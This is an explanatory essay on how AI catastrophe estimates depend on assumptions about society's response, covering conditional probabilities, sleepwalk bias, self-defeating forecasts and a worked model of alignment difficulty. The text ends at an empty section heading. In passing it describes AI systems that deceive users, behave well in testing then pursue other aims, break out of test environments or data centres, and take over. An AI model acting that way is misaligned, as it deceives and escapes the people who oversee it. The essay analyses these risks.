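# What AI catastrophe estimates assume about how society will react

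## Three different probabilities behind one question

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a civilisation-scale disaster. Depending on the study, that disaster may be human extinction, humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, or the death of a tenth of the people alive. No AI catastrophe has happened before, so the estimates are based on judgment rather than past frequency. Researchers collect them in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and prominent people give them in interviews. Each estimate depends partly on what AI will be able to do and partly on how people will respond, but most are published without any mention of the response.

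The most widely used question comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 who received this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others received a version about human inability to control AI systems (median 10%) or a version limited to the next 100 years (median 5%). None of the three wordings specifies how governments, companies or the public will behave. Researchers also put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

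Two imaginary researchers, Anna and Boris, agree on every technical question. Both think the chance of catastrophe is 30% if companies and governments carry on as they do now, and 5% if there is a serious effort to contain the danger. Anna answers 30% because she takes the question to be about what happens if nothing changes. Boris answers 15% because he allows for a 60% chance that the serious effort happens. Both readings of the question are legitimate. But a reader who sees only the two answers will wrongly suppose that Anna and Boris disagree about the technology, and that she thinks it is twice as dangerous as he does.

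### Elicitation, conditional probability and dependence

*Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people who know a subject. Analysts use it where records are missing. *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) traces part of its history to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which drew on expert opinion when nobody had yet observed an accident at a nuclear plant. Later reactor studies tightened the procedure so that outsiders could trace each number to its source. Usually, the experts give the judgments, a facilitator runs the session, and an analyst prepares the questions and processes the results.

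Werner and colleagues consider an elicitation successful if it faithfully captures what the experts believe. An elicitation can do this even when the experts know very little. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey know AI, but they have no known special skill at forecasting, especially not at forecasting what parliaments will do.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. A house might have a 2% chance of flooding this year, but a 60% chance if the river bursts its banks. Mathematicians write the second probability as P(flood | river bursts), with the assumption after the bar.

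Two things are *dependent* for an expert if learning about one would change the expert's probability for the other, and *independent* if it would not. Werner and colleagues point out that dependence in this sense is a property of a person's beliefs, so the same two things may be dependent for one expert and independent for another. For Anna and Boris, catastrophe depends heavily on whether society acts. Somebody who thinks that no law, pause or safeguard could hold back a superhuman AI would give the same probability of catastrophe whether or not society acts, so the gap in the survey question would not affect that person's answer.

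### The three estimates and how they fit together

Let C be the catastrophe and R a specific response by a set date, such as a binding international limit on AI training by 2030.

The *no-response estimate*, P(C|not R), is the probability of catastrophe if no response beyond a stated baseline occurs. Anna gave this one. The *given-response estimate*, P(C|R), is the probability of catastrophe if the stated response does occur. The *all-things-considered estimate*, P(C), has every likely response already counted in, and this is what Boris gave. One more number, the *response probability* P(R), joins them:

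P(C) = P(R)·P(C|R) + P(not R)·P(C|not R)

The reasoning is short. Either the response happens or it doesn't, so every catastrophe belongs to exactly one of two groups: catastrophes despite a response, and catastrophes without one. The chance of landing in a group is the chance of its condition multiplied by the chance of catastrophe under that condition. Adding the two gives the total. With Boris's numbers:

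0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

Suppose society responds in 60 of 100 possible futures, and 3 of those 60 end in catastrophe anyway. It does not respond in the other 40, and 12 of those end in catastrophe. In total, 15 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe.

Werner and colleagues suggest using counts like these to correct a common error, in which experts confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. Of the 40 futures without a response, 12 end in catastrophe, which is 30%. But 12 of the 15 catastrophes happen without a response, which is 80%. Experts also confuse conditional probabilities with joint ones, and the joint probability of no response and catastrophe is 12%, or 12 of all 100 futures. An expert asked for "the chance of a catastrophe with no response" could give any of these three figures, but only the 30% is a no-response estimate.

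The all-things-considered estimate always lies between the other two, and the response probability determines where. If two forecasters both put the risk at 30% without the response and 5% with it, one who gives the response a 10% chance arrives at 27.5%, and one who gives it a 90% chance arrives at 7.5%. Their estimates differ nearly fourfold even though they hold the same technical views about AI. So it matters whether forecasters underrate how hard people work to avert a disaster they can see coming, a tendency critics call sleepwalk bias.

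Agreement can mislead in the same way. Suppose a third researcher, Clara, thinks that unchecked AI has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, that a response would cut this to 10%, and that the response is 90% likely. Her overall estimate is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.6), or 15%, the same as Boris's. The two would appear to agree in a table of survey results, but their estimates of the risk from unchecked AI differ by a factor of two.

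Responses also vary in strength, and the identity can include a term for each level. Boris's 60% chance of a response might consist of a 30% chance of a strong response, which leaves a 2% risk, and a 30% chance of a weak one, which leaves an 8% risk. The total is 0.006 + 0.024 + 0.12, still 15%. His 5% given-response estimate is therefore an average over responses of very different strength, and such an estimate means little unless the response is specified.

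### The estimates in published figures

Prominent people's estimates usually circulate as bare percentages. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%, and a statement by Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, that the odds of extinction within a decade are over 10%. It is unclear whether any of these estimates takes society's response into account.

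Some citations of a risk estimate include the condition attached to it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two high estimates of extinction risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, which makes his figure a no-response estimate. If Williams thinks regulation or a slowdown is likely and would be effective, his all-things-considered estimate could be well below Irving's.

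News reports can also drop the condition. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover. He separately estimated an overall chance of perhaps 20% that, within a year, AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quoted both statements but opened by saying a coin toss might be the best odds available over the next year or so. That presents an estimate for the most reckless path as a general forecast and adds a time limit that the quoted sentence did not have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, led with a third estimate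 from Christiano. Dividing the 50% by the 20% or the 10% would not show how much Christiano expects society to help, because the estimates cover different events and time spans.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, added the condition to the 2023 survey question itself: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." The 89 people they tracked at a Harvard book talk gave a median answer in the 40–60% range before the talk, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added sentence may have pushed answers up. This comparison can't show by how much, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. A clean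 test would give both wordings to the same kind of people at the same time.

### What counts as a response

A *response* is an action that governments, developers or the public take because of AI danger and that could change the risk. Common examples are laws, halts or delays by developers, technical safeguards, and public pressure.

Governments make new laws, but they also use powers they already hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* recounts that in June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Some legal measures can go ahead without federal involvement. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) advise decision-makers to look at the promising ones, and mention legal protection for outside researchers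 as a near-term improvement.

Developers can hold a model back, as Anthropic did voluntarily with its Mythos model, or stop a line of work. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, including the heads of the AI labs and the leaders of a couple of countries, could probably bring about a slowdown, but that the lab heads only want to take steps that others take too. Curi, Mills and Fried reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders were by then publicly asking for somebody to slow the race. The small number of people involved matters for estimating P(R) because a small group can move fast but can also deadlock.

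Technical safeguards include methods for inspecting what a model is computing or for proving that software behaves as specified. They are hard to classify because some of this research would happen anyway and belongs in the baseline. Only the extra work prompted by the danger is a response. Public pressure mostly works through the other actors, so the risk stays about the same until companies or governments act. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) describes how the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, drew attention to AI safety, and then asks whether companies and governments can agree to act.

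A carelessly worded baseline excludes only some of these responses. Kestin and Soares's sentence rules out *external* intervention, so a respondent could still assume that the companies restrain themselves. Williams's condition rules out regulation and a coordinated slowdown but allows for better safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest version, a "business as usual" scenario in which organisations and governments continue existing practices and add no further AI-specific measures. All three produce no-response estimates, but each defines "no response" differently.

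A response probability needs the same care. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, as did the median superforecaster (a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The export-control directive came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because the models were already out. Nor could anyone use that 50% in Boris's calculation, because his 5% was for a serious effort to contain AI, and one blocked release might barely reduce the risk.

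Responses also differ in timing, with some prompted by warnings or tests before any harm and others coming after harm. If the catastrophe is extinction, a response after harm has to follow a smaller, earlier harm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought such a harm likely, giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Some forecasters in that survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Their answers were all-things-considered estimates that included a response after harm.

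The size of the harm may not predict the reaction well. Simon MacDougall, a privacy strategist quoted in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), observed that the biggest event does not always drive new regulation, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter. Responding after harm also takes time, and forecasters on both sides of the Institute's survey agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to respond.

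### Which estimate for which decision

Anyone betting on whether an AI catastrophe will happen needs the all-things-considered estimate. An insurer that covers AI disasters pays out only if one happens, and society's response affects whether it does. If Boris is right, an insurer that bases its price on Anna's 30% charges twice what the risk warrants.

The all-things-considered estimate can mislead people who are setting priorities. Suppose everyone is sure that a strong response is coming, so the estimate falls to 5%. A ministry sees this, decides the problem is minor and moves its AI safety staff elsewhere, even though they were part of the expected response. The no-response estimate avoids this problem because it gives the probability of catastrophe if people neglect the danger.

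It also has a weakness, which is that a single funder or researcher doesn't choose between everybody acting and nobody acting, and needs to know how much their own contribution changes the total probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He reckons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the identity, each percentage point added to the response probability lowers P(C) by a hundredth of the gap between the no-response and given-response estimates. For Boris the gap is 25 points, so raising the chance of a response from 60% to 61% lowers the risk by a quarter of a point. If the catastrophe is extinction, that would save over 20 million lives by Gowers's reckoning.

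Judging a policy requires comparing the given-response estimate for that policy with the no-response estimate. Boris's 15% can't serve as the "before" figure because it already includes a 60% chance that the policy is adopted. Measured from 15%, adoption seems to lower the risk by 10 points, when the difference between having the policy and not having it is 25 points. The 25-point difference measures the policy's effect only if both estimates describe what would happen if the policy were imposed or withheld. That can differ from what an observer should conclude on learning that a society did or did not adopt it.

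## The claim that forecasters underrate society's reaction

A forecaster who underestimates the probability that society will respond to a danger will overestimate the all-things-considered risk. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Stefan Schubert argued that people habitually make this mistake by assuming that humanity will sleepwalk into a disaster. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug. Schubert thinks most or all of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't worked hard to prevent it, and that the predictions left out this work.

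A forecaster can also underrate how effective people will be once they act. This separate mistake makes the given-response estimate itself too high.

### Predictions and warnings

Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out who will try to stop it and how. The second is that people mix up predictions and warnings. A *prediction*, in his sense, is what the speaker would bet on, so it is an all-things-considered estimate. A *warning* is what the speaker thinks will happen unless people take appropriate action, so it is a no-response estimate. Anna's 30% is a good warning, but anyone who takes it as a prediction will think she is more pessimistic than she is.

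The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who merely extended a trend has made an error and should lower the number. A forecaster whose warning was heard as a prediction can keep the number and only needs to label it as a warning.

Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, had already noticed that such statements may commit a speaker to little. "If A isn't done, then B will happen" is often a call to do A. As a forecast, it may mean only that B will become more probable if A isn't done. It may mean that B would happen if A weren't done, but that people will almost certainly do A. Or it may mean that B will probably happen whether or not anybody does A. A listener who can't tell which of these the speaker means doesn't know whether B is unlikely or nearly certain.

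Schubert argues that warnings work badly, which may be why people flatly predict disaster instead. Everyone knows that somebody will do something, so "if nobody acts, there will be a disaster" leaves the audience fairly comfortable, whereas a flat prediction is more alarming. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* finds a similar pattern in climate science, where researchers are usually more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. It suggests they worry that allowing for society's efforts in a forecast would weaken the concern behind those efforts.

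That worry depends on readers not knowing what the forecast assumes. The same essay points out that the footballer Mohamed Salah keeps trying to score even when forecasters expect Liverpool to win. He knows the forecast assumes he will try. A minister reading a 5% risk of catastrophe may not know that the estimate already assumes an effort to prevent it.

Schubert called sleepwalk bias a *pro tanto* reason for less pessimism, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it. He added that people who study existential risk have thought about the question a lot, so they may have overcome the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also warned against using the argument to justify less work on these risks, given the stakes and how few people were working on them.

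### Disasters that people failed to prevent

One reader replied to Schubert by listing disasters that happened even though people had time to act. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, but diplomats didn't resolve it. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but the crew didn't fill the lifeboats. The reader also listed Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, which Hitler's generals failed to talk him out of, and the 2008 financial crisis.

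Schubert replied that such cases could show either that people sometimes sleepwalk, which he had never denied, or that observers made the opposite forecasting error and counted on action that never came. Only the second would be evidence against his claim, which is that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. The 2008 case does look like that error. As the reader told it, private traders assumed they could be reckless because the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Their confidence that the authorities would respond made the disaster more likely.

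Another commenter cited a much bolder claim by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity finds a way to avoid every slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Adams listed famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American debt. Other commenters disputed these examples. One said Malthus predicted that food would run out *if* population grew without limit, and it hasn't grown that way. On this reading, Malthus gave a warning that later generations counted as a failed prediction. Another doubted that the Cold War was an example, since it ended with a Soviet collapse that surprised everyone, after the world had come very close to a nuclear launch several times. A third noted that a shrinking deficit still adds to the debt. Schubert distanced himself from Adams's claim because it is a prediction of how things will turn out overall, and his own is not.

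Trading examples can't show how common the bias is. One commenter suggested checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but admitted that this would be hard. Even scoring the outcomes is difficult, and the commenters couldn't agree on whether climate change was a disaster that had already happened despite the warnings. For each predicted disaster that didn't happen, someone would have to judge whether people prevented it, luck prevented it, or it was never going to happen. The sample also couldn't include a case in which people failed to prevent human extinction.

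Schubert later added conditions under which he would expect sleepwalking. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. It may be uncertain or hard to observe, as with the financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities). It may be visible but not salient enough, especially to voters, to override more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may hinder a response, as in 1914 and with the climate. Or the problem may be technically harder than people first thought.

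He guessed that people don't separate these cases enough, so their forecasts of inaction vary less from case to case than actual inaction does. For AI, this guess matters more than the average bias. Suppose eight dangers in ten are slow and visible, and people fail to act on these 10% of the time. The other two are fast or hidden, and people fail to act on them 80% of the time. The average rate of inaction is 24%. A forecaster who predicts 40% for all ten is too pessimistic on average. The forecaster shows sleepwalk bias about the eight slow, visible dangers but is far too optimistic about the other two. Anyone who wants to correct an AI estimate for sleepwalk bias first has to say which group AI belongs to.

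### When a published forecast can still be right

A prediction of disaster that prompts people to prevent the disaster is now usually called a *self-defeating prediction*. Predictions about people, unlike predictions about the orbit of Halley's comet, can affect the outcome because they become part of the situation people respond to. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), describes the opposite case, using the example of a sound bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. In a footnote, Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

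Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Herbert Simon, who had election polls in mind, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, both disagreed in 1954. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their shared reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the result once people have reacted to it. A published forecast P* is correct if R(P*) = P*. Mathematicians call such a P* a *fixed point*, and "stable forecast" is a plainer name. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that one must exist if the result stays within bounds and changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes.

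The proof for a single probability can be shown on a graph, with the published risk on the horizontal axis, the resulting risk on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The curve of resulting risk can't be below the diagonal at a published risk of 0%, or above it at 100%. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

For an AI forecast, take Boris's no-response estimate of 30% and given-response estimate of 5% again, and assume that the response probability is three times the published risk p, up to a maximum of 100%. With the 25-point gap between the two estimates, the resulting risk is

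0.30 − 0.25 × 3p = 0.30 − 0.75p

A stable forecast has to equal the risk it produces:

p = 0.30 − 0.75p, so 1.75p = 0.30 and p ≈ 0.171

| Published risk | Response probability | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 17.1% | 51.4% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 75% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 90% | 7.5% |

Only a forecast of about 17% stays true once published. The 30% forecast scares people into reducing the risk, so it turns out too high. The 5% forecast reassures them, and the risk ends up five times as high as forecast. This is Schubert's point that optimistic predictions may be self-defeating too.

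In this example, a forecaster could find the stable number by trial and error. Publishing 30% leads to a risk of 7.5%, publishing 7.5% leads to 24.4%, and publishing 24.4% leads to 11.7%. The gap between the published forecast and the resulting risk shrinks by a quarter each time. But if the response probability were five times the published risk, the stable forecast would be 13.3% and this procedure would never reach it. The estimates would end up alternating between 5% and about 24%.

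Sometimes there is also no stable forecast. Suppose a government will act only if the published risk is 10% or more. Any forecast of at least 10% then produces a risk of 5%, and any lower forecast produces 30%. A reader of the self-defeating-predictions essay, who corrected its suggestion that such forecasts can't be accurate, gave the example of a friend who deliberately runs a half-marathon in a different time from the one you predicted. The reader thought such cases unusual, and uncertainty about whether the government will act can make a stable forecast possible again. If the chance of action rises steadily from zero at a published risk of 9% to certainty at 11%, the stable forecast is about 10.6%. In the model of markets in Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980), however, a correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless it rests on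 a very narrow class of data.

Rochberg quotes Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is, and that their argument does not address whether correct private prediction is possible. Palacio-Vera adds that finding the stable number requires knowing the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecaster, so forecasters may never find that number. This is a serious obstacle for AI forecasts. The factor of three used above is invented, and the stable forecast would be 24% with a factor of one and, as above, 13.3% with a factor of five.

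Perdomo has shown how to do without the continuity condition. His forecaster may choose at random among several forecasts, learns from many observed outcomes, and can always be made accurate on average. The method suits predictions about thousands of patients or pupils, but it offers little help with an event that can happen at most once.

He also shows that a stable forecast can be a bad one. In the example, suppose the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. Publishing the stable 17.1% then has an expected penalty of 0.142. The lowest expected penalty, 0.118, comes from publishing 27%, although the resulting risk is under 10%. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that a forecaster who can influence the outcome is rewarded both for accuracy and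 for making the outcome more predictable. Frightening people into action makes survival more likely and therefore easier to predict. Someone who cared only about survival would publish 34%, which in this example makes the response certain and lowers the risk to 5%.

Forecasters are therefore tempted to exaggerate, but Rochberg saw that doing so risks their record for accuracy. He also described how audiences discount a speaker whose motives they can guess, as basketball players do when their coach promises them a win. If ministers come to believe that AI researchers inflate their numbers, the factor of three shrinks and the next honest forecast prompts less action.

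The self-defeating-predictions essay recommends publishing the two conditional estimates, which avoids most of this problem. "30% without the response, 5% with it" stays true whether or not people react, provided that publication changes only whether the response happens and not how well it works. The forecaster can then warn people about the 30% risk without presenting it as the overall forecast.

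### Whether people will see the danger from AI and act

Matthew Barnett applies Schubert's idea to AI most fully in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). He argues that many stories about AI disaster rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In a 2022 scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, a virus designed with AI kills about a thousand people, another AI tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets the news as fast as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible because people understand oil spills and don't expect them to get worse every year, whereas harm from a new and poorly understood technology would make people worry about what comes next.

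Barnett thought that events had already shown Schubert to be right. By November 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had published a statement that mentioned extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. These events are good evidence that society was not ignoring AI's risks entirely, but weaker evidence of a lasting response, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

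A commenter on Barnett's post blamed the oversight on the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people who think about AI risk for a living were libertarians who expected little from government and had learned to avoid politics. This is one person's impression, but it offers a cause that is missing from Schubert's list and would affect this group in particular. Some of the same people had also misjudged covid. *Coronavirus as a test run for X-risks* (2020) collected predictions, from LessWrong users and government scientists, of worse outcomes or a weaker reaction than occurred. *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) admits to the same mistake about covid and accuses AI forecasters of repeating it by imagining today's world with one very powerful model added and nobody reacting to it.

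The covid comparison is flawed because people could see covid killing. The 2020 post attributes the reaction to a consistent but *short-term* aversion to danger, and such an aversion needs a danger that people can already feel. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* makes this objection more generally, arguing that a civilisation survives only if some mechanism keeps correcting its course, and that the feedback for existential threats is generally loose. Nobody can adapt after an extinction the way a town can build a dyke after a flood.

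People disagree about how visible the danger from AI will be. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, pictured a small team in a basement building a self-improving AI whose abilities would explode within weeks or hours. In 2017 he argued that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning no event after which everybody knows that it is time to act and that acting won't look foolish. Barnett replies that the basement story now looks very unlikely, because companies are rolling out ever more powerful systems on a large scale and people are noticing.

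People notice the technology, but its danger could still be hidden, because a model might behave well in testing and pursue other aims later. Barnett expects regulators to take this possibility seriously because he thinks that people listen to experts and that AI's abilities will grow over years, leaving time to demonstrate the problem. In 2023 he gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He did not claim that the tests would catch every deception. His case depends heavily on gradual progress. If abilities jump within weeks, AI meets Schubert's first condition for sleepwalking, and earlier public attention helps only through the rules it has already produced.

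Visible evidence may not be enough either. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that the evidence is already public but that most people and institutions have not absorbed it. It says policymakers are not planning for the possibility that technology executives' predictions of superintelligence within two years will come true. Barnett has nearly the opposite worry, that governments will act hastily and badly. His example is a 1998 US copyright law that banned bypassing copy protection even when no copyright was infringed, and that may have discouraged cryptography research.

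If Barnett is right about bad laws, the high probability he gives to a response should lower an AI risk estimate less than it seems to. If a response is 90% likely but would only cut the risk from 30% to 25%, the all-things-considered estimate is 25.5%. He allows that AI might be so hard to make safe that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, though he saw no strong evidence for this. Someone who thinks AI is that hard to make safe can accept everything Schubert says about sleepwalk bias and barely change their estimate.

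AI is also profitable, and a company that slows down alone may lose business to a rival. This is the free-riding that Schubert thought makes sleepwalking more likely. Palacio-Vera's own model shows how this could affect a forecast. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Hermits, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, make predictions self-defeating, while trackers, such as depositors in a bank run, make them self-fulfilling.

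The 17% calculation assumed that a more frightening forecast leads to more action, which may be true of voters. But the heads of the AI companies sound more like trackers, since by Irving's account they only want to take steps that others take too. If they believe a forecast that nobody will slow down, none of them will. A forecaster who gave the response a low probability would then be right, partly because the companies had read the forecast.

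## How reaction links alignment difficulty, timelines and catastrophe

The calculations so far assumed that society is equally likely to respond however dangerous AI turns out to be. But people mostly respond to a danger because they notice it, and they are more likely to notice a large one. The chance of a response and the chance of catastrophe therefore both depend on how dangerous AI is. A forecaster who overlooks this shared cause can be right about the overall chance of a response and still get the total risk wrong.

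### A model with two kinds of world

*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Nobody knows how hard alignment will be for systems much more capable than people. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it is hard, meaning that ordinary engineering leaves many powerful systems with unintended aims, and a 70% chance that it is easy.

The difficulty of alignment affects how visible the danger is. If alignment is hard, the weaker systems that come first will probably misbehave where people can see it, by lying to users or breaking out of test environments. Suppose such warning signs appear in seven of every eight worlds where alignment is hard, and in one of every eight where it is easy.

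Suppose warning signs appear in 7/8 of the worlds where alignment is hard and 1/8 of the worlds where it is easy. Suppose also that society mounts a serious response in 90% of the worlds with warning signs and 10% of the worlds without them. The chance of a serious response is then (7/8 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.1) = 0.8 if alignment is hard, and (1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.1) = 0.2 if it is easy.

The response, finally, affects the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it halves that risk, from 40% to 20% if alignment is hard and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. All these numbers are invented. Here is what they imply for 10,000 possible futures:

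| Alignment | Response | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 2,400 | 20% | 480 |
| Hard | No | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Easy | Yes | 1,400 | 1% | 14 |
| Easy | No | 5,600 | 2% | 112 |
| All | | 10,000 | 8.5% | 846 |

The all-things-considered estimate is 8.5%.

Another forecaster might share all of these views but assume that society is equally likely to respond whether alignment is hard or easy. Society responds in 3,800 of the 10,000 futures, so this forecaster uses 38% in both cases. The risk is then 32.4% if alignment is hard and 1.6% if it is easy, or 10.9% overall.

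The forecaster has the average response exactly right but wrongly spreads the responses evenly. This moves some of them from hard worlds, where 100 responses prevent 20 catastrophes, to easy worlds, where 100 responses prevent one, so the estimate of catastrophe comes out too high. Schubert guessed that people make this kind of error, with forecasts of inaction that vary too little from case to case. Checking how often the forecaster's predicted responses come true would not reveal the error unless the check separated mild dangers from severe ones.

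The size of the error is a covariance:

0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.20 − 0.01) ≈ 0.024

The first two factors measure uncertainty about how hard alignment is. The third is how much more likely a response is when alignment is hard, and the last is how much more a response achieves in that case. If any factor is zero, assuming independence causes no error. For example, someone who is sure that alignment is hard can use a single response probability, as long as it is the 80% and not the 38%.

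### Why the worlds that respond end badly more often

Society's response halves the risk of catastrophe in both kinds of world, but across the same futures taken together, catastrophe is more common where society responded. Of the 3,800 futures with a response, 494 (13.0%) end in catastrophe, compared with 352 (5.7%) of the 6,200 without one. Someone who saw only these two percentages would wrongly conclude that responding more than doubles the risk.

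Suppose instead that something imposed the response in every future, whatever the difficulty. The 3,000 hard futures would then produce 600 catastrophes and the 7,000 easy ones 70, for a risk of 6.7%. If something prevented the response in every future, there would be 1,200 and 140 catastrophes, for a risk of 13.4%. On this comparison the response halves the overall risk, which matches its effect within the hard futures and within the easy ones.

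The two comparisons give opposite results because the groups in the observed one differ in how often alignment is hard. It is hard in 63% of the futures where society responds, but in just under 10% of those where it doesn't. Learning that society responded therefore makes it more likely that alignment is hard, and with these numbers that raises the estimated risk of catastrophe more than the response itself lowers it. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

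The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around this difference between seeing and doing. Galles and Pearl (2013) illustrate it with a garden sprinkler in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*. If you see that the sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but you can't infer either if you turned it on yourself. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) contrasts the chance of rain after someone sees a low barometer reading with the chance after someone sets the reading to low by hand.

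In Pearl's notation, P(C|R) is the probability of catastrophe given that a response happened, and P(C|do(R)) is the probability if somebody makes it happen. To calculate the effect of an action, Galles and Pearl replace the equation that normally determines the variable being set with the chosen value. In the sprinkler example, this removes the season's influence on the sprinkler. In the AI model, it removes the influence of warning signs on the response but leaves the difficulty of alignment unchanged.

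With d standing for difficulty, the two probabilities are

P(C|R) = Σ P(d|R) · P(C|R, d)

P(C|do(R)) = Σ P(d) · P(C|R, d)

The two versions differ only in their weights. The observed version weights the hard worlds by 63%, which gives (0.63 × 20%) + (0.37 × 1%) = 13.0%. The imposed version weights them by the original 30%, which gives (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 1%) = 6.7%.

A *confounder* is a factor that triggers an action and also affects the outcome. Galles and Pearl give the example of a patient who vomits after taking a drug, perhaps because of the drug and perhaps because of the illness it was meant to treat. The standard remedy is to evaluate the action separately at each level of the confounder and then average, as the second formula does. This works only if the analyst has included every important confounder. For example, competent governments might be more likely to respond and also better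 at handling AI in other ways, in which case the table would need separate rows for competence.

Nobody can observe difficulty directly, but in this model a forecaster can use warning signs instead, because difficulty affects the response only through them. Given warning signs, the risk is 30.5% without a response and 15.3% with one. Without warning signs, the figures are 4.2% and 2.1%. Averaging over the 35% chance of warning signs again gives 13.4% without a response and 6.7% with one. If the labs or governments also had private information about difficulty, this method would fail, because their decisions would then depend on more than the signs everyone can see.

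The identity that joined the three estimates at the start, P(C) = P(R)·P(C|R) + P(not R)·P(C|not R), always holds for *observed* probabilities, which here give (0.38 × 13.0%) + (0.62 × 5.7%) = 8.5%. Using the imposed probabilities instead gives (0.38 × 6.7%) + (0.62 × 13.4%) = 10.9%, which repeats the independence error. So Boris's 15% is correct if his 30% and 5% are what he would believe on learning what society did. If they are his views about what a response would *cause*, the 15% is correct only if he thinks a response is equally likely however dangerous AI is. If he expects people to respond more when the danger is greater, and expects the response to do more good in those cases, his total should be lower than 15%.

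### What "if society does not respond" can mean

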